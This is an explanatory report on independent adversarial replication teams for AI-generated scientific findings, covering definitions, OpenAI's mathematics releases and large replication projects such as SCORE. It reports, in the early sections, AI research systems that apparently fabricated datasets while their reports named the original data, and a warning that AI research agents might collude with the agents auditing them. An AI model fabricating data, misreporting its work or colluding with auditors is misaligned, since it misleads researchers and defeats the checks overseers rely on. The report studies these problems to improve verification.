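# Independent adversarial replication teams for checking AI-generated scientific findings

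## What would an adversarial replication team do?

An adversarial replication team is a group of experts paid to find out whether a scientific result fails and to publish the answer either way. The team is independent of the producer, meaning the person, group or company that released the result. Reformers have wanted something like this for ordinary science for years. The newer idea is to have such teams check AI-generated findings, which are claims in science or mathematics for which an AI system did the main reasoning, analysis or search, regardless of who signs the paper.

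One argument for adversarial replication teams is that AI systems can propose hypotheses in bulk, while specialists still examine them slowly and largely by hand. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting backlog as a bottleneck that could hold science back. Independent checks were already slow before AI. A study of early settlement at Monte Verde, in Chile, waited almost fifty years for an independent team to repeat the work (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2026). That team came to a very different date, which the original researchers dispute. AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models, also have a commercial interest in people believing their models' results. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, it acknowledged that the level of verification varied among them,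 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

In an invented example, an AI system searches public data on forty tumour cell lines and reports that a certain drug kills cells more readily when a certain gene is very active. If the link is real, doctors might one day measure the gene's activity in a patient's tumour before prescribing the drug.

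*Reproduction* means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether the result is the same. The checker runs the producer's code on the data from the forty cell lines and looks for the same correlation. This can catch serious problems. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests of two AI research systems by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. Both systems seemingly made up datasets at times and ran the analysis on those, while the final report named the original data.

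A *robustness check* keeps the data but changes the analysis in reasonable ways. The AI system had to decide how to measure the gene's activity, which cell lines to leave out and what counts as dying readily, and another competent analyst could have decided differently. Suppose the forty lines include a dozen leukaemias, which tend both to have the gene switched on and to be sensitive to the drug. If the team compares leukaemias only with other leukaemias, and lung tumours only with other lung tumours, the link between the gene and drug sensitivity disappears. The claim then fails its robustness check, even though the original analysis reproduced exactly.

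*Replication* tests the same claim with new data or a new experiment. Here, a laboratory grows fresh cells, switches the gene off in half of them and adds the drug. A link can hold up in every reanalysis of the original forty cell lines and still not appear in the new cells, either because it was a fluke of those forty or because every reanalysis used the same faulty measurements. Conversely, buggy code may happen to point to a real link.

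These definitions follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The centre adopted them during SCORE, its large study of social and behavioural research. It reports from that study that successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication. The terms are used inconsistently. The centre admits that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, and so were replications. The US National Institutes of Health, in definitions quoted in Sensible Medicine's *Research Integrity in an Era of AI and Massive Amounts of Data*, uses "reproducibility" for testing a hypothesis through several different methods. A team has to state which check it did, because a press release that calls a finding "independently reproduced" might mean that someone did a year of new lab work or that someone reran existing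 code.

### What "adversarial" adds

A conventional replicator tries to follow the original procedure closely and see whether it gives the same result. An adversarial team begins by asking what else could have produced the result, and picks the tests the claim is most likely to fail. In the example of the gene and the drug, the gene may simply mark fast-dividing cells, which many cancer drugs kill more easily. The link could also be due to chance, since a system that searches some twenty thousand genes will find a few striking correlations even in noise. The team can test for this by checking how often a randomly chosen gene does just as well.

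Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did almost exactly this to KOSMOS, an AI research system. KOSMOS had proposed that the activity of a cell line's DNA-damage-response genes predicts how strongly the protective p53 pathway reacts to radiation. Only four cell lines had complete data. The correlation across them was weak and negative (−0.40), and 75.6% of 10,000 random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so the proposed genes did no better than random ones. KOSMOS also claimed that the activity of a single gene, CDO1, predicts how strongly breast cancer cells turn up a particular group of genes after irradiation. This claim held up much better. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. The audit is strong evidence that CDO1 stands out in those data, but it used the same datasets as KOSMOS, so the finding still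 needs to be replicated in new data.

A checker who wants a claim to fail can usually make it fail by using too few samples or running a sloppy experiment. Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington have proposed a definition that rules this out, under which a study counts as a replication only if any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. If the claim is that a drug kills certain cells, for example, the team must decide before it starts what it would conclude if the cells die and what it would conclude if they don't. Reporting a sound result as faulty is as much a failure of the team's work as missing an error, so the team should be paid for finding out whether the claim holds. A bonus for every claim it refutes would encourage false alarms, and a fee that depended on the producer's goodwill would encourage agreement.

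An adversarial replication team's attitude resembles that of a red team, a group assigned to argue or act against its client's plan, belief or product to expose weaknesses. Unlike a red team's client, however, the producer of a finding should not be able to shelve the replication team's report.

### What independence requires

Nobody on the team should have worked on the result or be hoping for a job with the company that produced it. The team also needs independent funding, which is harder to arrange. Furnas, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *A Funders' Tithe for Reproducibility Centers*, suggested that large science funders set aside about 10% of their outgoing grants for non-profit centres, one per field, with their own scientists, strict conflict-of-interest rules and freedom to choose which studies to examine. Their plan concerned ordinary published research, but the same reasoning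 applies to AI-generated findings, because a centre funded by a fixed share of public grants does not depend on the approval of the companies whose results it checks. It would still have to watch for capture, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Even without payments, capture can happen through access to models, career prospects or a shared outlook.

Even a well-funded team can do little without the data and code. *AI is wrestling with a replication crisis* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that 31 scientists had complained in Nature that a Google Health study of breast cancer detection gave too little information about its code and testing for anyone to do anything with it. Detailed logs from the producer are not enough either. *XScientist* (2026), which describes a system for recording every step of an AI system's research, acknowledges that an operator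 who controls the data, the records and the trust settings can fabricate a consistent history. In the invented gene example, the team should therefore itself download the cell-line data from the public archive and write at least some of its own analysis code.

To protect the right to publish, Furnas and colleagues would give each centre its own open-access journal. It would print both successful and failed replications, and no outside editor could reject the failed ones. Replication teams also need to be as open as the researchers they check. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes a cautionary case from the autumn of 2026, in which an anonymous auditor used AI tools to check 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and reported 147 serious problems. The auditor posted the audit without its code or data, six days before a California vote on a wealth tax.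 Zucman called it an "AI hit job". Without the code or the auditor's name, outsiders had little way to tell whether Zucman was right.

### How this differs from existing checks

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's argument holds together, and they seldom rerun the analysis, let alone the experiment. Undark reports that Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted at an AI conference whose reviewers did not know that the author was a machine. Those papers may be correct, but a reviewer who has only the text cannot tell a real dataset from an invented one. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code behind AI research, which would help, but they are already short of people to do it. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific teams that include AI agents, reports that submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning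 conferences, grew 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024 with no matching growth in reviewers.

Producers also check their own work, sometimes carefully. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents an AI research system with built-in audit agents. Its developers evaluated it with seeded errors, which are mistakes planted in material under review to measure how many the reviewers catch. They took 50 claims from a report, corrupted 25 of them using a catalogue of eight types of corruption, and asked an automated auditor to identify the corrupted claims. In a companion trial, eight machine-learning researchers looked for errors in an AI-generated paper, half of them with an audit agent's help. Planting errors is a good method that an outside team could also use, but eight people is a very small trial, and the developers chose which kinds of mistake to plant. A reader commenting on *Principles for Meta-Science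 and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a group that would recheck AI safety papers, wrote that AI companies presumably already replicate internally any safety technique they mean to adopt. They may well do so, but outsiders benefit only if the companies publish what they find.

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the team's job by checking every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written in a language such as Lean. This method does not work for the findings about the gene and the drug. Cornelio and colleagues note that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms to reason from, and that errors can enter when someone translates an informal problem into a formal statement.

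Adversarial replication differs from safety testing of AI models, which examines how a model behaves, for instance whether it will help a user build a weapon. A replication team checks whether a claim about the world is true, and even a well-behaved model can produce a false one. Independence is a problem for both. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. New York State has since launched a testing programme with more than 80 scientists, though Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what the companies disclose publicly.

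### Checking while losing the skill to check

The leukaemia problem in the invented example is easy to spot for someone who has spent years working with cell lines and hard for anyone else. Spotting it takes unassisted expertise, which is the ability to judge a result in one's field without help from an AI system. Much of this expertise is never published. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists acquire it by doing research, so a world that handed all its research tasks to AI would eventually stop producing experts and then have nobody able to evaluate a surprising claim from a machine.

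The tasks at risk include reading papers, writing code, preparing samples and inspecting data, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists among the routine work through which junior scientists learn. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that a junior researcher who delegates the planning of experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive. Adversarial teams hire for that skill, so if many researchers never learn it, AI will produce more findings while leaving fewer people able to test them. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which human reviewers can no longer do the job and AI-generated reviews replace theirs.

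So far this is mostly argument, and the available data are weak and indirect. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about their problem-solving in three waves. Confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%, and by the last wave 74.0% consulted AI on such problems. The paper interprets this as a sign that skills are eroding. But these are self-reports, and people who have caught an AI system making a few mistakes might reasonably become less confident without becoming less able. More relevant is a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Position*, in which reliance on AI coding assistants reduced conceptual understanding. Neither result shows that working scientists have become worse at judging claims in their own fields.

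One reply is that AI will make checking so cheap that the supply of experts matters less. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose machine-run checking of published work across the sciences, because earlier large efforts needed large numbers of specialists. Pielke also thinks the cost of independent checking has collapsed, although he still regards expert human judgment as irreplaceable for now. The savings are most plausible for reproduction and robustness checks, which use existing data. Somebody still has to do lab work such as growing cells, and to know which comparison could undermine the claim.

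### Does such a team exist?

No standing, paid team of this kind appears to exist for AI-generated findings as of November 2026. The nearest body is a group of nine mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September 2026, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, the group will review emerging results and help assess their significance. Its members take no pay from OpenAI and may criticise the company in public. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un grupo asesor de matemáticos* (2026) reports that they have a say but no veto. They are well placed to speak freely, but they are not paid to try to break proofs, and the group has not endorsed the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI has handled another claimed proof, on a problem in mathematical physics, even more privately. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach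 to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147 pages until it is convinced that they are correct, which prevents hostile outside experts from looking for errors in them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes, for AI safety research only, that adversarial replication be the default and that independent verification bodies be rewarded at least as much as original discovery. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. It describes a market in which AI agents do research and an independent laboratory earns a bounty for replicating the results, and it warns that the agents proposing ideas might collude with the agents auditing them. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for people to replicate AI safety papers, whether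 humans or AI did the research, choosing them by how influential they are and how likely they seem to fail.

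## What has happened when outsiders checked AI-generated findings?

No standing team checks AI-generated findings, so the work has been done by whichever experts had the time and interest. The best-documented cases come from mathematics. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, a solution to a famous problem about fluids in September, and hundreds more results in October. Critics of these and other announcements have made four complaints: some results are wrong; some are unoriginal, because someone else had already found the result or supplied the main idea; some are unintelligible, even to specialists; and some are true, but the announcement claims more than the work supports.

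In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, objected right away. He marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but the solutions were other people's, and it took someone who knew what "open" meant on the website to spot the error.

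### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times reports that the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

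About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI put the number at 300. For the rest, readers had only the model's written argument.

OpenAI made the first corrections within a day of releasing the manuscripts. On 7 October it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI attached a notice to each explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Lee describes the sign error as elementary and writes that some of the amended papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results. Techno-Science's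 *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counts 719 manuscripts in the collection after the withdrawals.

Reports disagree about who caught the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* also credits the company. Press accounts of the withdrawal notices mention an explanation of the gap but not who found it. OpenAI's version is more specific, but OpenAI has a reputation to protect. If its version is right, the audit found the error within a day of publication and could presumably have found it beforehand.

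The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised make up 2.4% of the 722, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody has checked the whole collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

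These volunteers started with the problems they cared about. A famous problem attracts many more readers than an obscure one, which may attract none, so the errors that volunteers report are weak evidence about the collection as a whole. A team could estimate the error rate by drawing far fewer than 722 manuscripts at random and checking each one thoroughly, but nobody appears to have done this.

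Many readers couldn't get far enough into the papers to look for errors. A senior colleague of Lee's found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other authors. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

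Critics also complained about what OpenAI left out. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published by a working group in June 2026, emphasises transparency, disclosure, human responsibility and independent verifiability. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power it used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. But it didn't name the model, and International Business Times reported that it didn't release the prompts either. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders can't rerun the process that produced the manuscripts, but they can still check the proofs.

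Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands. The failures would matter a great deal if the model had been searching for correlations in data, as in the gene example, because about 40 of 4,000 worthless hypotheses would pass a test that has a 1 percent false positive rate. In mathematics, they would mostly help people judge how capable the model is, since they have no bearing on whether a given proof is correct. Several mathematicians suspect, for instance, that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific ones. If they are right, nobody had been trying to solve some of the "open problems". OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

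In its defence, OpenAI says it never presented the manuscripts as finished papers. It described them as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might have problems. It keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, and Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, promised further formal proofs and corrections. OpenAI also committed to better citations and exposition in its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. That would have had little downside for OpenAI, and it would have spared readers the sign error if the affected manuscripts had no formal proof.

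### The ten results of August 2026

Two months earlier OpenAI had published a much smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which outsiders have examined more closely. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each main result. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the outside checking. It covers 18 reports by reviewers on individual chapters, collected by 27 August, less than four weeks after the release. As of those reports, no confirmed substantive error remained in any of the ten main results.

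An early report appeared to have found an error. Chapter 6 concerns a game repeated many times in parallel and asks how quickly the players' chance of winning every round shrinks. One step of the proof assumes that the players have won a certain set of rounds and considers the average probability that they lose one of the others. The manuscript marks a loss with a bar over the symbol for a win. The reviewers had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software that dropped the bar. Without it, the formula referred to winning and was wrong. When the reviewers looked at the typeset page, they saw the bar and withdrew the objection.

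This was a false alarm. The reviewers had correctly refuted a formula that the manuscript didn't contain. The two Sienickis, who had taken part in the chapter 6 review themselves, kept the withdrawn objection on the public record along with the reason for withdrawing it. An adversarial team working under time pressure will make similar mistakes, so it would be sensible to show the producer each alleged error before publishing, as long as the producer can't block the report.

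Chapter 8 proves an inequality about the volumes of convex shapes. Neither of the two reviewer reports on it identifies an error. One recommends minor revisions, while the other asks for major ones because several passages are too compressed for anyone to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a gap in the proof and a missing derivation that a reader could fill in. A replication team would need a category like this, because both "confirmed" and "refuted" would misreport the result for chapter 8.

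Other mathematicians provided a different kind of evidence by reaching similar results independently. Chapter 7 of OpenAI's document is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. The chapter shows that it is hard even to find a point whose distance is within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where *n* is the number of dimensions. A later preprint by Song raises this factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). A closer approximation is at least as hard to find as a looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two use the same definitions and Song's proof is correct.

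Chapter 4 received weaker support. OpenAI claimed an infinite family of counterexamples to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. In concurrent work, Zhou constructed a single pair. One pair is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm the infinite family. Zhou also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A flaw in how OpenAI's models reason about these objects could in principle affect both papers, so their results are less independent than those of two groups working without AI.

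The audit's 18 reports don't represent 18 independent reviewers or 18 complete checks, and three of the chapters received only one report each. The Sienickis helped organise the reviews they summarise and used generative AI in writing the article. Still, together with the formal proofs and the follow-up papers, the audit makes it fairly likely that the main results are true.

Some of the results may also be less new than OpenAI said. Experts who read the document over the following days concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's press release had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That statement would be misleading even if every proof were correct. The reviewers of chapter 5 had a milder complaint of the same kind: they thought its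 proofs were very probably correct, but wanted a clearer separation between the new constructions and the established methods behind them.

### Paying experts to grade proofs

First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems, is the closest of these cases to a paid checking team. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI said at least five attempts were likely to be correct but reversed its judgment on another it had been confident about. OpenAI's confidence was not a reliable guide to whether an attempt was correct, even with its reputation at stake and specialists watching.

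For the second round, the organisers paid expert graders to meet at Harvard for two days and assess proofs from four AI systems, one from OpenAI and three from university groups. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. Lauren Williams, a mathematician on the First Proof team, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". So paid experts working together can check proofs much faster than journals do, at least when the organisers have chosen the problems and recruited suitable graders in advance. A team facing 372 families across most of mathematics would have neither advantage.

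### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that such a flow can break down.

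About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours turning the result into a formal proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million.

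Two weeks later, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean check had succeeded and that the community seemed to agree on this basis that the proof was correct. But Lee writes that AI-generated formal proofs have had problems, including the one for Navier–Stokes, though she doesn't say what the problems were. The Clay Institute has also been more cautious. By October it was calling the problem "apparently" solved and said that people still had to analyse and verify the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Its rules call for a long deliberation, and it has not accepted the solution so far.

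The main complaint has been that people can learn little from the proof, which is a real problem but a different one from an error. Gómez-Serrano said the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones and teaches little as it stands, although he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. People had hoped solving the problem would give them new tools for understanding turbulence, but a proof that only a computer can follow doesn't provide them.

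There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes, citing circumstantial evidence, that OpenAI knew much more about their approach than it has disclosed. He also says the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs in its search. It acknowledges their priority on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but considers this a different problem from the one it solved.

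To settle this, an outside investigator would need OpenAI's records of what the agents were given and what they looked up, not just a closer reading of the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that what is at stake for everyone else is whether researchers can safely use an AI lab's tools on unpublished work.

### An enzyme system and two machine-learning papers

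In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system in a 21-hour effort involving 950 agents. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, the discovery may be sound but not new. It would still matter whether Claude used what the researchers typed in or reached the same finding from published data, but the finished result looks the same in both cases.

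Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way around the shortage of qualified checkers. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The authors had already thought hard about these questions, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

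Two papers are too few to show how often AI research fails, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. But the study suggests that working code and a completed analysis are a poor guide to whether specialists will accept the conclusion. A replication team could also use the study's design to test an AI system on questions whose answers a few experts already know, before relying on the system's answers to questions nobody has studied.

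### Which failures can replication detect?

Replication is good at detecting wrong results, such as a link between a gene and a drug that fails to appear in fresh cells. Mathematicians have no new data to collect, so their nearest equivalent is a separate proof of the same theorem or a stronger one, like Song's. However, a separate proof can confirm a theorem without exposing a mistake in the original argument. People find mistakes like the sign error in October by reading the proof line by line or trying to write it in Lean.

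Unoriginal results pass replication easily, since someone has usually replicated them already. The Erdős solutions would have passed any test of whether they were true, because they came from existing papers. Bloom was able to detect the problem because he knew his own list. A replication team would therefore need someone whose job is to search the literature and ask leading people in the field whether they have seen the idea before. When the earlier work is unpublished, as in the Navier–Stokes and enzyme disputes, the team would also need the producer's logs, and it could do little if the producer refused to share them.

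A team can sometimes verify a result it doesn't understand. Lean verified the Navier–Stokes proof before anyone had properly understood it. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for a mathematician who hopes to use the method elsewhere. Experimental results can't be verified this way, because a laboratory has to work out what the producer did before it can repeat it. A team that gives up on a result because it can't understand it should report this and say how long it tried. Otherwise the result will look as though nobody had ever doubted it.

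Replication catches some overstatements. If an AI system reports that a drug works on breast cancer cells in general, and a new experiment finds the effect in only two of ten cell lines, the claim was too broad. But no experiment or proof can test claims like the one in OpenAI's August press release about a decade without progress. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest separating the statement the computer checked, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement the producer advertised. A person has to judge whether the checked statement matches the published theorem, and whether the theorem justifies the press release. A replication team therefore needs to write down the advertised claim before starting work, and report on both that claim and the narrower one it was able to test.

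## What have large replication projects and institutes found?

Nobody has yet checked AI-generated findings in large numbers, so most of the evidence on organised checking comes from checks of human research. The largest source is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a project on the social and behavioural sciences that began in 2019 and reported its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it, and 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). DARPA wanted to know whether people or machines could predict which published claims would hold up, so the project had to check claims to test the predictions.

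About half of the papers that SCORE tested with new data replicated. When independent analysts reanalysed the original data in their own way, about three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. When researchers repeated the original analysis, they got at least roughly the same numbers for about three-quarters of the papers. They couldn't try this for most papers, because the authors hadn't made their data available.

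### Earlier projects in psychology and cancer biology

SCORE followed a decade of smaller projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with only 36% of the replications. By the usual convention, an effect is significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), who ran SCORE's replications, put the success rate across several such projects at roughly half in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The effects in the replications were also about half as large as in the original studies.

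The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology is closer to the gene and drug example, because it needed bench laboratories. It planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and by 2021 had completed 50, from 23 papers. Missing data, methods and materials stopped many of the others. The papers described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail to design a replication, so the team had to ask the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors didn't reply or gave no help.

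### How SCORE ran its replications

SCORE's organisers randomly sampled 3,900 papers from 62 journals, with each journal and each year from 2009 to 2018 represented, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. The sample stopped being random when they looked for research teams with the right expertise and equipment. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the completed ones, presumably because many psychology experiments are fairly easy to repeat. SCORE's replication rate therefore describes findings that a team was willing and able to test, and the rate may be higher or lower for research that is expensive or difficult to repeat.

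Before starting, each team wrote a plan for its methods and analysis. An independent editor sent the plan to outside reviewers, and to at least one original author if any agreed to review it. SCORE told everyone to aim for a good-faith test of the original claim, which could mean changing the procedure. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the claim was about. Agreeing on this is much easier before the data come in, because nobody knows yet which choice will help their side. Once the editor approved a plan, the team registered it on the Open Science Framework, an online archive, so any later change would be visible.

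The replications were also large, with a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. The median replication had 99.6% statistical power, which means that it had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original study if that effect existed.

However, those power figures are correct only if the original study got the size of the effect right. If the true correlation is 0.10, which was the median in SCORE's replications, a study of 545 people would have only about a 65% chance of detecting it. Some of SCORE's failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that were much smaller than the original papers reported.

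The most common test of success is whether the replication finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this test, 49.3% of the 164 papers replicated. For another 40.4%, the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each claim separately raises the success rate to 55.1% (151 of 274). Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the sample included only 13 education papers, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

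Effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage would have happened even if the original researchers had done everything right, because SCORE tested only positive results, and a study is more likely to come out positive when luck has inflated its estimate. An AI system that searches twenty thousand genes and reports the strongest correlation selects much more severely, so the effects it reports should also shrink in replication, probably by more.

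### Why thirteen measures gave different answers

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to the same set of replications. One measure counted only 28.6% as successes and another counted 74.8%, while the middle result of the thirteen was 49.3%. The rates varied partly because some measures applied to only some of the papers.

Suppose a study reports that a new teaching method raises test scores by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 18. The interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. Two teams then repeat the study. Team A tests sixteen times as many pupils as the original study and finds a gain of 3 points, with an interval from 1 to 5. Team B tests the same number as the original and finds a gain of 6 points, with an interval from −2 to 14.

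| The replication succeeds if… | Team A (3 points) | Team B (6 points) | Success rate in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| its effect is significant, with the same pattern as the original | succeeds | fails | 49% |
| its confidence interval contains the original effect | fails | succeeds | 29% |
| its effect lies within the original study's confidence interval | succeeds | succeeds | 39% |
| it can't rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting (here, about 6 points) | fails | succeeds | 69% |
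| the two studies combined give a significant effect with the original pattern | succeeds | succeeds | 75% |

Team A has shown that the teaching method probably works, but much less well than the first study suggested. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on what someone wants to know. A psychologist testing a theory may care only that the effect exists, but a school deciding whether to retrain its teachers needs to know whether the gain is 10 points or 3.

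The table also shows that a weak replication can pass most of the tests. Team B learned much less than Team A but fails only one of the five, because its confidence interval is wide enough to include very different effects. Passing is even easier when the two studies are combined. If Team B had found a gain of only 2 points, which alone would be almost no evidence, the combined estimate would be 6 points and still significant. Tyner and colleagues warn that the combined measures may be useful only when it is safe to assume that publication bias hasn't inflated the original result.

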